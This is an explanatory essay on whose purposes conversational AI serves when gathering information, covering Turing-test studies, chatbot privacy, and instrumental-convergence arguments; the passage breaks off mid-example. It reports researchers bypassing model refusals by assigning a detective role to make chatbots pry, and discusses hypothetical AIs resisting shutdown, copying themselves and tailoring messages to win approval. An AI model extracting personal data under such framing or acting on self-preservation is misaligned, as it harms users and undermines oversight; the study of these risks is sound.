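# Whether machines that pass the Turing test would gather information for machine or human purposes

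## The Turing test, and three meanings of a machine's agenda

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, described it in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. For decades no program convincingly passed. Some large language models, programs that learn to produce text from the statistical patterns in very large collections of writing, now pass for human in short conversations.

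Writers on the Turing test have mostly argued over what a pass would show about intelligence. Using machines that pass raises a different question, which is whose purposes the information they gather would serve. An operator, meaning the person, company or state that runs a system, can use such a machine to interview job applicants or question customers, and can use other software to read the letters and messages that people write to one another. The information people supply may serve the operator, the people themselves, or possibly some purpose of the machine's own, and the conversation alone seldom reveals which.

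### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started with a game that involves no machine. The players are a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The players type, ideally over a teleprinter linking the two rooms, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

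Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He wanted to know whether interrogators would make as many mistakes in this version as they had when both players were human. That comparison is the closest his paper comes to a pass mark. The figure people usually quote comes from a later passage, where he forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

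People have nonetheless often treated the forecast as a pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, whose organisers used that mark to announce that a chatbot, "Eugene Goostman", had passed. Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges forgiving.

Turing assumed that the machine would do best to answer as a person naturally would. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

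In Turing's game, the human interrogator gathers information by asking questions, and the machine succeeds by revealing as little as it can about what it is. The question of whose purposes a machine serves when it gathers information concerns the reverse situation, in which the machine asks, listens or reads and the person answers, usually with no game in progress and no reason to be on guard. Results from Turing's game are relevant here only because they indicate how likely a person is to notice that a machine is asking the questions.

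### What the tests have found

Some modern Turing tests, though not most, include ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, as a check on the judges. Judges who cannot tell it from a person are probably guessing or not paying attention. ELIZA follows hand-written rules. In its best-known script it plays a psychotherapist, picking keywords out of what the user types and turning them into a question or an invitation to go on. It asks questions and seems to listen, but it uses the answers only to compose its next line.

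Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest of the three-party tests, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a program, on a split screen for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median of eight messages. Some of the models got only background about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

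With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, as the human in 73% of games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%, so interrogators found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people it was compared with. LLaMa-3.1, from Meta, scored 56% with the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa-3.1 scored 38%. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 23%, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested without a persona, scored 21%. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it did not match their idea of an AI; one thought an AI would not be so rude.

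Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, they tried to follow Turing's text as closely as they could, so they set no time limit, as he had set none for the game itself. They also ran the game between a man and a woman to get the comparison he had asked for. In that game interrogators were right in 16 of 37 trials, about what they would get by guessing. Against GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, they were right in 36 of 37. By Turing's comparison GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, and the sample, though small, is large enough to show it.

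The third test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had preregistered the prediction that the machine would fail, because models see far less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each judge sent written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers together, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, meaning the judge chose the lowest confidence rating. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because it does not differ significantly from chance. That is a lenient standard with so few judges. Leaving out the undecided verdicts, the results are compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds of the time.

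### Why the results differ

The tests are easier to compare when all of them count the same thing, namely how often the judge correctly picked the person.

| Test | Model | Persona | Time per game | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | GPT-4.5 | Researchers' own: young, introverted, slang | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | GPT-5 | The same | 15 minutes | 41% |
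| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Researchers' own: student, formal language | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | The model's own | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided |

Temtsin and colleagues object largely to the time limit. They argue that five minutes split between two witnesses leaves little room for probing, and their own interrogators took about fourteen minutes on average to decide. The evidence that longer games help interrogators is mixed at best. In Temtsin and colleagues' own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 allows a fairer comparison, since it used the same persona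 at both lengths. Prolific workers picked it as the human 65% of the time in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues would predict such a drop, but the samples are too small to distinguish it from chance. The long Finnish games are not a strong counterexample either, because every participant was judging and answering at once, and the average judge asked only about five questions.

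The persona had a large effect, doubling GPT-4.5's score in the American test. The Christchurch prompt also gave the model a persona, a student at the university, but told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors. It asked the model to wait before replying. A language model can't do that by itself, so unless the test software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did, the speed of the replies may have been a clue that they came from a machine.

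The Finnish results suggest why formal language may have been a disadvantage. In 23 rounds the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the answer, and they were right in 2 of them, undecided in 6 and wrong in 15. The model had written its own prompt from a short description of the experiment, with instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. The researchers also had it match the length of the human's answer, which removed another difference that judges might have noticed.

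Judges also differed in how often they were fooled. LLaMa-3.1 with its persona fooled 65% of the Prolific workers but 45% of the undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about its lunch spots and slang. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not consistently improve accuracy. Judges who said strange things or typed commands, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, tended to be more accurate, but few did either, and most made small talk.

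GPT-4-Turbo was the oldest language model in the table, which probably explains part of the Christchurch result. But age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because interrogators in an earlier two-party test judged GPT-4, a closely related model, to be human 54% of the time when it had a persona. Testing a newer model with a better persona under the Christchurch rules would resolve much of the uncertainty. The results so far support only the claim that recent models with a suitable persona can pass for human for at least fifteen minutes among ordinary people who are actively trying to detect them. People who aren't trying will presumably be no better at detecting them.

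Other tests from 2026 help show how far that claim extends. Machines are easier to spot in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and classified about 73% of them correctly. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which a system imitates a particular person to people who know that person. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues preferred it to a human friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real researcher to it in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs statistically from chance, so the study shows little beyond the fact that such a system is worth testing further.

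### Machines that ask, and machines that read

Machines already act as the interrogator in some tests. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that researchers often call it a "reverse Turing test" because a machine does the judging. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) gave the same sets of human and machine answers to human interrogators and to GPT-4 or GPT-5. *Human or Machine?* tried nine models as judges of its spoken dialogues, and the models were right about 45% of the time on average, well below the human listeners.

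In those studies the machine only classifies the material it is given. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, let machines talk before classifying anyone. They put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Afterwards every participant, human or not, had to name the humans in the room. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people. Even here, the machine only had to determine whether each participant was human, while an employer, an insurer or a police force would want to know much more about a person.

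We learn little from the ordinary tests about how well a machine asks questions, partly because asking them can give it away. The American interrogators wrote down reasons for their verdicts, and among the most accurate were those about how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back. The Christchurch prompt instructed the model to do this only rarely. A machine that has to hide what it is may therefore have to limit its questions, while one whose job is to interview people has a reason to ask many.

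Words can reach a machine in two ways. In the first, the machine converses with a person, asking questions that the person answers. Passing for human matters here because people may say different things to a person than to a program. In the second, the words go to a machine reader, which is software that takes in text or speech addressed to people. It may sort or summarise messages before the person addressed looks at them, or it may read them in place of that person, who never looks. A machine reader doesn't need to imitate a human, because the writer already believes that a human will read the message.

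In some of the San Diego conversations, participants were typing to a program without knowing it. Jones and Bergen then published the anonymised transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used 557 pairs of the dialogues to test how well language models can judge which witness was human. This probably harmed nobody, but conversations that strangers held for a game became material for machines to read. Private archives raise a more serious concern. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to people's stored messages, and that the strongest public objection to one such product was that the other people in those conversations had never agreed to it.

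### What "agenda" can mean

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job. A program that signs as Sam, a recruiter, sends her a message and asks which shifts she can work, why she left her last job and what she earned there. She answers as she would answer a person. Saying that Sam has an agenda could mean any of three different things, and the transcript might read the same in each case.

Her answers may serve the employer. The operator's purpose is what the operator wants the information for, whether or not the people who supply it know or agree. The employer may want to know whether she can work nights, as she would expect. It may also want to know her last wage so that it can offer no more than it has to, and she would probably have kept that to herself had she known the reason. Both are human purposes, so a machine that gathers information for human purposes does not necessarily do so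 for the good of the person who answers.

Alternatively, the program may use the applicant's answers to raise a score. The employer wants people who will stay and work well, but a ten-minute chat cannot measure either, so the developers give the program a number to raise, such as how closely her answers resemble those of earlier recruits who stayed for a year. This number is a proxy objective, a measurable score that a system is built to raise in place of what its operator wants. The score can rise without the operator getting what it wants. Perhaps the resemblance depends mostly on writing in short sentences. If no one checks, the program will keep asking whichever questions raise the score, the employer will get worse recruits than it thinks, and the applicant will lose the job because she writes long sentences. Although a person chose the number, the program is then using her answers for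 a purpose that no person wanted.

The third possibility is that her answers serve an unassigned goal, which is one that a system pursues although neither its operator nor its user assigned it. Sam might, for example, keep steering the conversation towards the computers at her last workplace and who had access to them, because the answers would help it copy itself somewhere the employer could not switch it off. The employer never asked for this, and the score does not reward it. This example is invented, and we would need evidence to know whether anything like it happens in practice.

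In principle, someone who controls the system could tell these apart by experiment, though the applicant cannot. If the question about past wages disappears when the employer loses interest in them, it served the employer. If the questions shift when the developers change the score, the score was causing them. Questions that remain after both changes suggest an unassigned goal or an ordinary fault, and telling which would take more work. The last two meanings also overlap, because training a program on a score may leave it with an unintended tendency that persists after the score is removed. The example works on either route. The same three possibilities would arise without Sam if she had written a letter to the hiring manager and software had ranked the letters before the manager saw any.

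Three views follow from these distinctions, and each takes a different part of the example as typical.

- On the first, the purposes are those of whoever runs the machine, since passing for human implies no goals of its own; Jones and Bergen lean this way when they warn that simulated company could give the entities controlling it power over users' opinions and behaviour.
- On the second, a machine that has goals will gather information for itself, because knowing more helps with almost any goal, including goals that nobody gave it.
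- On the third, which its supporters back with figures on automated web traffic, words meant for people increasingly pass from one machine to another and serve no one's purpose at all.

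## The view that the machine gathers information for whoever runs it

On this view, talking convincingly is a skill, and the aims behind a program's questions are its operator's. The view is right only if a program can pass for human without having aims of its own, and if what it learns from people ends up serving its operator.

### A skill without an aim

The claim that passing the Turing test shows only a skill comes from a dispute about whether passing would be a catastrophe. Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist, had predicted that machines as intelligent as people would design more and more powerful successors, until humans could no longer control what happened next. Other commentators held that no machine could pass the test without human-level intelligence. Together, these claims implied that humanity would be in serious trouble once a program had fooled enough judges. Murray Shanahan,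 a professor at Imperial College London, denied that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed in 2014, arguing that human-level AI was still a long way off.

In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) rejected the inference that a machine that passes the test has human-level intelligence, though they did not challenge Kurzweil's prediction. They had organised Turing tests themselves, and they argued that a pass shows only "a capability in communication".

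During the 2014 tests at the Royal Society in London, the chatbot Cleverbot sent no replies for five minutes, apparently because of a technical fault, and its judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah count that as a failure to identify the machine, so on their scoring a computer could in principle pass while switched off. The scoring is generous, and a judge who felt certain that the other witness was human could have worked out that Cleverbot was the machine. Even so, the example shows that a pass records a judge's failure to identify the machine, which may have very little to do with what is happening inside it.

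Warwick and Shah's reasoning about intelligence also applies to aims. A computer that is switched off has no aims, and Eugene Goostman's transcripts suggest that a program can ask personal questions without having any use for the answers. It asked judges what they did for a living and where they lived. When one replied "I live in a prison of abstractions", the program asked to hear more about Prison and added that it liked to learn about different places. Warwick and Shah thought more happened in Eugene's conversations than in those of the human witnesses, and the questions were probably meant only to create that impression.

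The test's fame is another reason not to read much into a pass. Programmers have known about it for decades, so the first programs to pass were always likely to be ones that somebody had built or instructed to pass. If a train-scheduling program unexpectedly passed for human, we would have good reason to wonder what else it could do. We have much less reason to wonder about a program written to play a 13-year-old. The argument applies less well to large language models, because their developers build them for many tasks. But GPT-4.5 did well in the San Diego test only after the researchers had told it what sort of person to play, so the aim of passing again came from the people running it.

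This shows that passing the test isn't evidence that a machine has aims, but someone could accept everything in Warwick and Shah's paper and still believe that some machines have them. The argument that a machine gathers information for whoever runs it has to rest on machines that people have actually set to gather information.

### Interviewers that never tire

Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, describes a pattern in how AI has threatened privacy. A machine takes over part of the work of watching people, and surveillance then grows to a scale that human staff could never have managed. Calo, an American legal scholar, traces the concern to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. In 1976 Weizenbaum asked what speech recognition would be used for, given that the US Defense Department was the main sponsor of the research. The Navy talked of controlling its ships by voice, but Weizenbaum thought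 the obvious use was surveillance. A government that taps telephones needs a person to listen to every call, and he thought the shortage of listeners might be the only thing holding many governments back. Calo notes that speech recognition has also led to voice-controlled wheelchairs and computers for blind people, but he thinks Weizenbaum was right about surveillance.

Machines that converse can ask for information as well as listen for it. Calo's main example is SGT Star, an animated sergeant on the US Army's recruitment website that answered questions about the Army and responded to compliments. A single program could talk to thousands of people at once and record everything they typed. SGT Star asked for each visitor's name before the chat began. The site also invited visitors to give their date of birth and address for a more personal conversation. They could also give a friend's name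 and email address so that SGT Star could send the friend an invitation.

The Army's privacy policy reserved the right to use all of this for recruiting. When a visitor asked about privacy, SGT Star gave a scripted answer that described a narrower and more helpful-sounding purpose. It said the Army reviewed the conversations to make sure potential recruits were getting the information they needed. Calo thought the Army might use the transcripts to pick out promising candidates for a human recruiter to contact, and that it was unclear whether it might also use them to turn people away. At the time, gay soldiers could serve only if they did not reveal their sexual orientation. A young man who would never ask a human recruiter about that rule might ask SGT Star, and the Army would then have a record of his question even though the program had asked him nothing.

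Some of the advantages Calo lists come from B.J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher who studied how computers persuade people. A program can keep pressing when a person would tire, or would stop because the other person was angry or embarrassed. It can also store and search far more than a human interviewer can remember, and it can go where a stranger could not, such as a bedroom. Fogg also worried that a gadget's novelty might distract people from its purpose, and that computers' reputation for being unbiased might hide an intention to persuade.

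Businesses were using the same methods. Calo cites the Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr, who described ELLEgirlBuddy, a program that chatted with readers of a teenage magazine over instant messenger. It claimed to be sixteen, wrote about school, family and body-image problems, and occasionally recommended the magazine. Its owners recorded every reply across millions of conversations and used the record to strengthen readers' attachment to the program. Kerr noted that they could also use the record to target advertisements.

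These cases support the view well because neither program needed aims of its own to do any of this. Calo's paper also contains a warning about relying on how such encounters feel. In one experiment he cites, 96 volunteers could anonymously donate money or keep it, and those who saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, gave about 30% more. People can feel watched by a photograph, which collects no information, and they can presumably also feel at ease while an operator is collecting it.

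### CyberLover

The Army and the magazine put their names to their programs, but in December 2007 a Russian website announced one that would let anonymous buyers do something similar. According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), the site said that CyberLover, which was not yet on sale, could flirt with as many as ten women at once in internet chatrooms and persuade them to hand over their phone numbers. The sellers claimed that no woman had yet realised she was talking to a program. PC Tools, an Australian maker of security software, warned that identity thieves could use CyberLover.

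The program's sellers denied that they intended it for fraud. An employee who gave only the name Alexander told Reuters that the program could collect only what people were willing to tell it, and that a leak was possible only if someone was ready to share secrets after knowing someone for five minutes.

It is much less certain that anyone used CyberLover on a large scale. The Mail & Guardian's *Flirty computer program raises ID theft fears* (2007) carried PC Tools' claim that criminals were already gathering information with it. Two days later, Reuters reported the sellers' statement that it would not go on sale until around 15 February. BetaNews' *Seductive Russian chat bot tries to steal your private data* (2007) listed a price of $24.95, but described the site as a single page of dead links with a promise to return on that date. The Washington State Attorney General's Office repeated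 the warning to the public, but relied on the Reuters story. We can be fairly confident that somebody advertised the program and that PC Tools took it seriously. The claims that it fooled everyone and that criminals had adopted it come from companies with a commercial interest.

Even as an advertisement, CyberLover is a clear example of a machine serving its operator's purpose. Its settings let the buyer have it flirt with men instead of women, send people to a website, or talk them into adding credit to a mobile phone. It stored the information it gathered and, according to the Mail & Guardian, compiled a report on each person for its owner.

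### Instructing chatbots to pry

Alexander's defence assumes that people are willing to disclose a fixed amount, however they are asked. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in a randomised experiment, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (USENIX Security, 2025).

They built twelve chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions. The models were a small one from the French company Mistral and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3. One set of instructions was the ordinary default, which told the model to chat with the user. The other three told it to collect personal information, in different ways:

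- The direct chatbots were simply to ask for personal details in every exchange.
- The user-benefit chatbots were to deal with the user's request before asking, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful.
- The reciprocal chatbots were to do the same, but also to respond with sympathy, tell short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoid judging the user and promise confidentiality.

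All three models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask users for personal information. The researchers overcame the refusals by giving the models a role, such as a detective building a profile. This took only written instructions, not retraining. Zhan and colleagues note that public platforms let anyone set up a chatbot this way, and that OpenAI's store alone held more than three million custom chatbots.

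Six hundred people from Prolific completed the study, and 502 remained after the researchers removed those who had failed attention checks, barely chatted or ticked the same answer throughout. The researchers randomly assigned each person one chatbot to talk to about whatever they liked. Participants knew it was a chatbot, unlike the Reddit users whom researchers in Zurich tried to persuade through undisclosed AI accounts. They did not know that the chatbot might be trying to collect their details until the researchers told them afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

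| Instructions | Personal details obtained | Conversations in which people expressed discomfort | Share of 40 confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Close to none | Not reported | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 40% |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | 19% | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than default | None | 10% |

The chatbots told to pry collected far more personal information than the default ones, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some also talked about their health or income. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit chatbots to collect the most, but they collected no more than the direct ones. One reason may be that over half of the direct chatbots dealt with the user's request first without being told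 to.

Participants noticed the reciprocal chatbots' prying least. They felt the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated their questions as less relevant and harder to justify. One person who wanted advice on changing jobs was annoyed to be asked their name and age. Another wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal details about as often, yet participants trusted them about as much as the default chatbots and found their questions about as relevant. One said it was like chatting with a friend on a messaging app. A few found the borrowed stories inauthentic, and one asked why just an AI needed to know.

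The reciprocal chatbots also got more honest answers. Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they had given false information, then checked a sample against the age, country and other details that Prolific already held. Of the 61 people they could check, 57 had described their honesty correctly. More than four-fifths of the participants confirmed to have given false information had been talking to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, as the last column of the table shows. Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner, which is true for an operator who wants reliable answers and no complaints. An operator who only wants the most data would do better to ask directly and put up with some lies.

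The researchers also tried an ordinary form. It offered fifty new participants a more personal chatbot in return for some optional details, and 12 of them (24%) gave any. The three who completed every field all gave false information. With the large Llama model, by contrast, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. People also told the chatbots things that no form would have covered. One person who wanted ideas for a honeymoon explained how old the couple had been when they met and that a parent still opposed the marriage. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the researchers compared the form with their two most successful versions and the form had a button to skip it. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

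The experiment has limits. Each participant was paid for a single conversation on a university's website, and may have trusted the university. The researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, to keep participants' details from outside companies. In a preliminary check, however, GPT-4 gave similar responses to the same instructions.

The comparison with the default chatbots is the most useful evidence of whose purposes the questions served, because the models were the same and only the instructions changed. In about 85% of their conversations, the default chatbots rarely asked for personal details. Such questions became frequent when the researchers wrote instructions to ask them. If the models had their own interest in people's personal lives, we would expect it to show more when nobody was telling them what to ask. It would be hard to find more direct evidence of an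 operator's purpose, at least for three fairly modest models in short conversations. The comparison also undermines Alexander's defence, since how much people were willing to tell depended heavily on how the operator had told the program to ask.

### What happens to an ordinary chat

Most operators don't need to instruct a chatbot to ask for private information. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which users had revealed private medical records and payslips without any special encouragement. The main concern is then what the company does with the conversation.

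The company first stores the information, for a period that can depend on the user's choices. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether it could train its models on their chats. Anthropic keeps the chats for five years if users agree. Otherwise, according to its help page in October 2025, it keeps them in its storage systems for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's summary of its privacy changes, it also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

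Software may also check the chat for breaches of the company's rules and score it. If Anthropic flags a conversation for a breach, it keeps the text for up to two years and the score for up to seven.

Some lawyers would hold that little has happened to the user at this stage, because no person has read anything. Calo reports that Google gave users of its email service the same reassurance when it scanned their messages to choose advertisements. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". But a score can change what happens to a conversation before anyone looks at it, for instance by making the company keep it longer. It may also override the user's choice about training. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' policies, reports that under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, opting out of training does not cover chats flagged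 for safety review.

If ConductAtlas has summarised OpenAI's recent US policy correctly, it similarly lets the company train on what people type or upload unless they opt out. If users connect their phone's contacts, the company also keeps details from the address book, including those of people who do not use its services.

A newer purpose is advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that in its US policy of 30 April, OpenAI explicitly acknowledged for the first time that it receives data from advertisers on people's purchases and shares user information with marketing partners, who can use it to target advertisements. PPC Land also reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. According to ConductAtlas, the personalised advertisements go to people on the Free and Go plans.

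A user may not be dealing with the company whose model is answering. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* does not cover content that it processes for business customers, including those who build their own products on its models. Separate agreements with those customers cover that content. Someone who types a question to a shop's assistant may need to read the shop's terms, and will often not know which company supplied the model.

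Not all of these uses work against the user. Training may improve the product for the people whose chats went into it, and safety checks may protect others from harm. Policies also describe what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. But companies chose all the purposes in these policies, and none requires the chatbot to want anything.

### When the operator does not know

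Operators often don't know what their systems collect or infer, and this is the most serious difficulty for the view. It is hard to see how information can serve an operator's purpose when the operator doesn't know it exists.

Zhan and colleagues' experiment otherwise strongly supports this view, but their chatbots did not always follow instructions. The Mistral model usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, then went back to answering questions once the user asked one. The large Llama model tended to ask several questions at once, which irritated some users. The models thus behaved differently under identical instructions, and an operator who never read the transcripts would not have known how its chatbot was questioning people.

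Reading thousands of transcripts is a job for software. To count what people had disclosed, the researchers used another language model, which looked for 103 kinds of personal information. On a sample of 60 conversations, it agreed well with a human coder, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An older tool that does not use a language model scored 0.32, so an operator relying on it would have had a poor idea of what personal information the transcripts contained.

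Zhan and colleagues warn that vague or false answers may not be enough protection against inference, citing research in which language models worked out people's location, income, age and sex. Calo describes an earlier version of this concern. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Zarsky had argued that data mining, in which software searches large databases for patterns, can turn up facts that nobody knew. Calo asks, but does not try to answer, whether this creates personal information that people had never disclosed and perhaps did not know themselves.

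Defenders of the view can reply that the operator is still responsible because it chose to run the system and to record and keep the conversations. The machine can't take over that responsibility because, as Fogg argued in the work that Calo draws on, computers are not ethical agents and cannot answer for an error. Data-protection law similarly places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Zhan and colleagues acted on the same principle with their own transcripts. Participants had agreed to anonymous publication, but the researchers published none of the conversations because they found that a career history with a few dates could identify someone even without a name.

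The reply succeeds as an account of responsibility, but responsibility differs from purpose. A factory owner is responsible for a leak even if it benefits nobody. If an operator unknowingly holds a record that would reveal a user's illness, it can be accountable for the record without having wanted to know about the illness.

An operator may also find a purpose for information after the machine has gathered it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and did not test advertisements in it until 2026. A company that keeps conversations for years can think of uses for them that neither it nor the user had in mind at the time. Companies can limit this, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it applied its new rules on training and storage only to new or resumed chats. The view is therefore more accurate if an operator's purposes include keeping information in case it becomes useful.

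An operator's ignorance is also weak evidence that the machine is gathering information for itself. When the Mistral model drifted from its instructions, it asked for less information and fell back on answering questions, which is what developers train such models to do. A model that sought details nobody had told it to seek, and that its training had not rewarded it for seeking, would be much harder to explain on this view.

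## The view that a machine with goals will gather information for itself

Long before any language model passed for human, researchers had an explanation for why a machine would seek details nobody told it to seek. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, so a machine with a goal will probably look for information even if nobody asked it to. If nobody gave it the goal either, it is gathering the information for itself.

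The argument is about what a machine would do if it already had a goal. It does not treat passing the Turing test as a sign of having one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) even gives ELIZA as an example of a very simple program that people credit with more of a mind than it has.

### From chess to spying

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made an early version of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that he used "intelligent" to mean only that a system tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it.

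Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The goal does not include survival, but an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its chess. In the talk, Omohundro said the basic resources such systems would want are space, time, free energy and matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explicitly discusses information, which he expects systems to get by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

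Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, which are means to other goals, because they would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

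Bostrom thought agents would tend to value many kinds of information, because people and machines alike make better decisions when they know more. Even a modest goal can lead a machine to gather a lot of information. Suppose a machine has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again in case it made a mistake. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it never has a reason to stop.

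Neither writer treats learning about people as a separate drive, but their reasoning easily extends to it when people can affect the outcome. The chess robot would do better if it knew who might unplug it, when they were away and what would change their minds. Bostrom notes that people might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources. People can also help the machine by approving a request, sharing a password or explaining how an office works.

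### Good's theorem

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse knows that the champion jockey will ride it. She could also take into account many other facts about the race. Each body of evidence gives its own probability that Eclipse will win, and on one theory of probability both figures are equally correct, so it was unclear why she should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that she can expect to do at least as well by using the extra evidence, provided it is free.

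The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result before Good, in a note he never published, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof compares choosing before an observation with choosing after it. Let uᵢⱼ be the payoff from act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation. For each act j and result k, define

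f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

This is the chance of getting result k, multiplied by the payoff the reasoner would then expect from act j. A reasoner who chooses before the observation has to pick one act for all the results, and can expect at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). A reasoner who waits can pick the best act for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Good's theorem is that

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

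A reasoner that waits for a result before acting cannot expect to do worse than if it acted at once, because it can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The value of information is how much better the reasoner expects to do by learning the result before choosing. This value is zero if the same act would be best whatever the result, and positive otherwise.

### Choosing between two messages

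Suppose a program needs an official's approval, which is worth 10 to it, while a refusal is worth nothing. It can send only one message. Message A, about saving money, persuades officials of type X, who make up 60% of the total. Message B, about safety, persuades the other 40%, who are type Y. Each message fails with the other type.

If the program asks nothing, it should send message A, which has an expected payoff of 6, compared with 4 for message B. If it could first ask a question that revealed the official's type for certain, it would always send the right message and expect a payoff of 10, so the question would be worth 4.

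Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the question identifies each type correctly 80% of the time. The table gives f(j, k) for each message and answer.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Message A | Message B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to type X | 56% | 4.8 | 0.8 | A, 4.8 |
| Points to type Y | 44% | 1.2 | 3.2 | B, 3.2 |
| Total | 100% | 6 | 4 | 8 |

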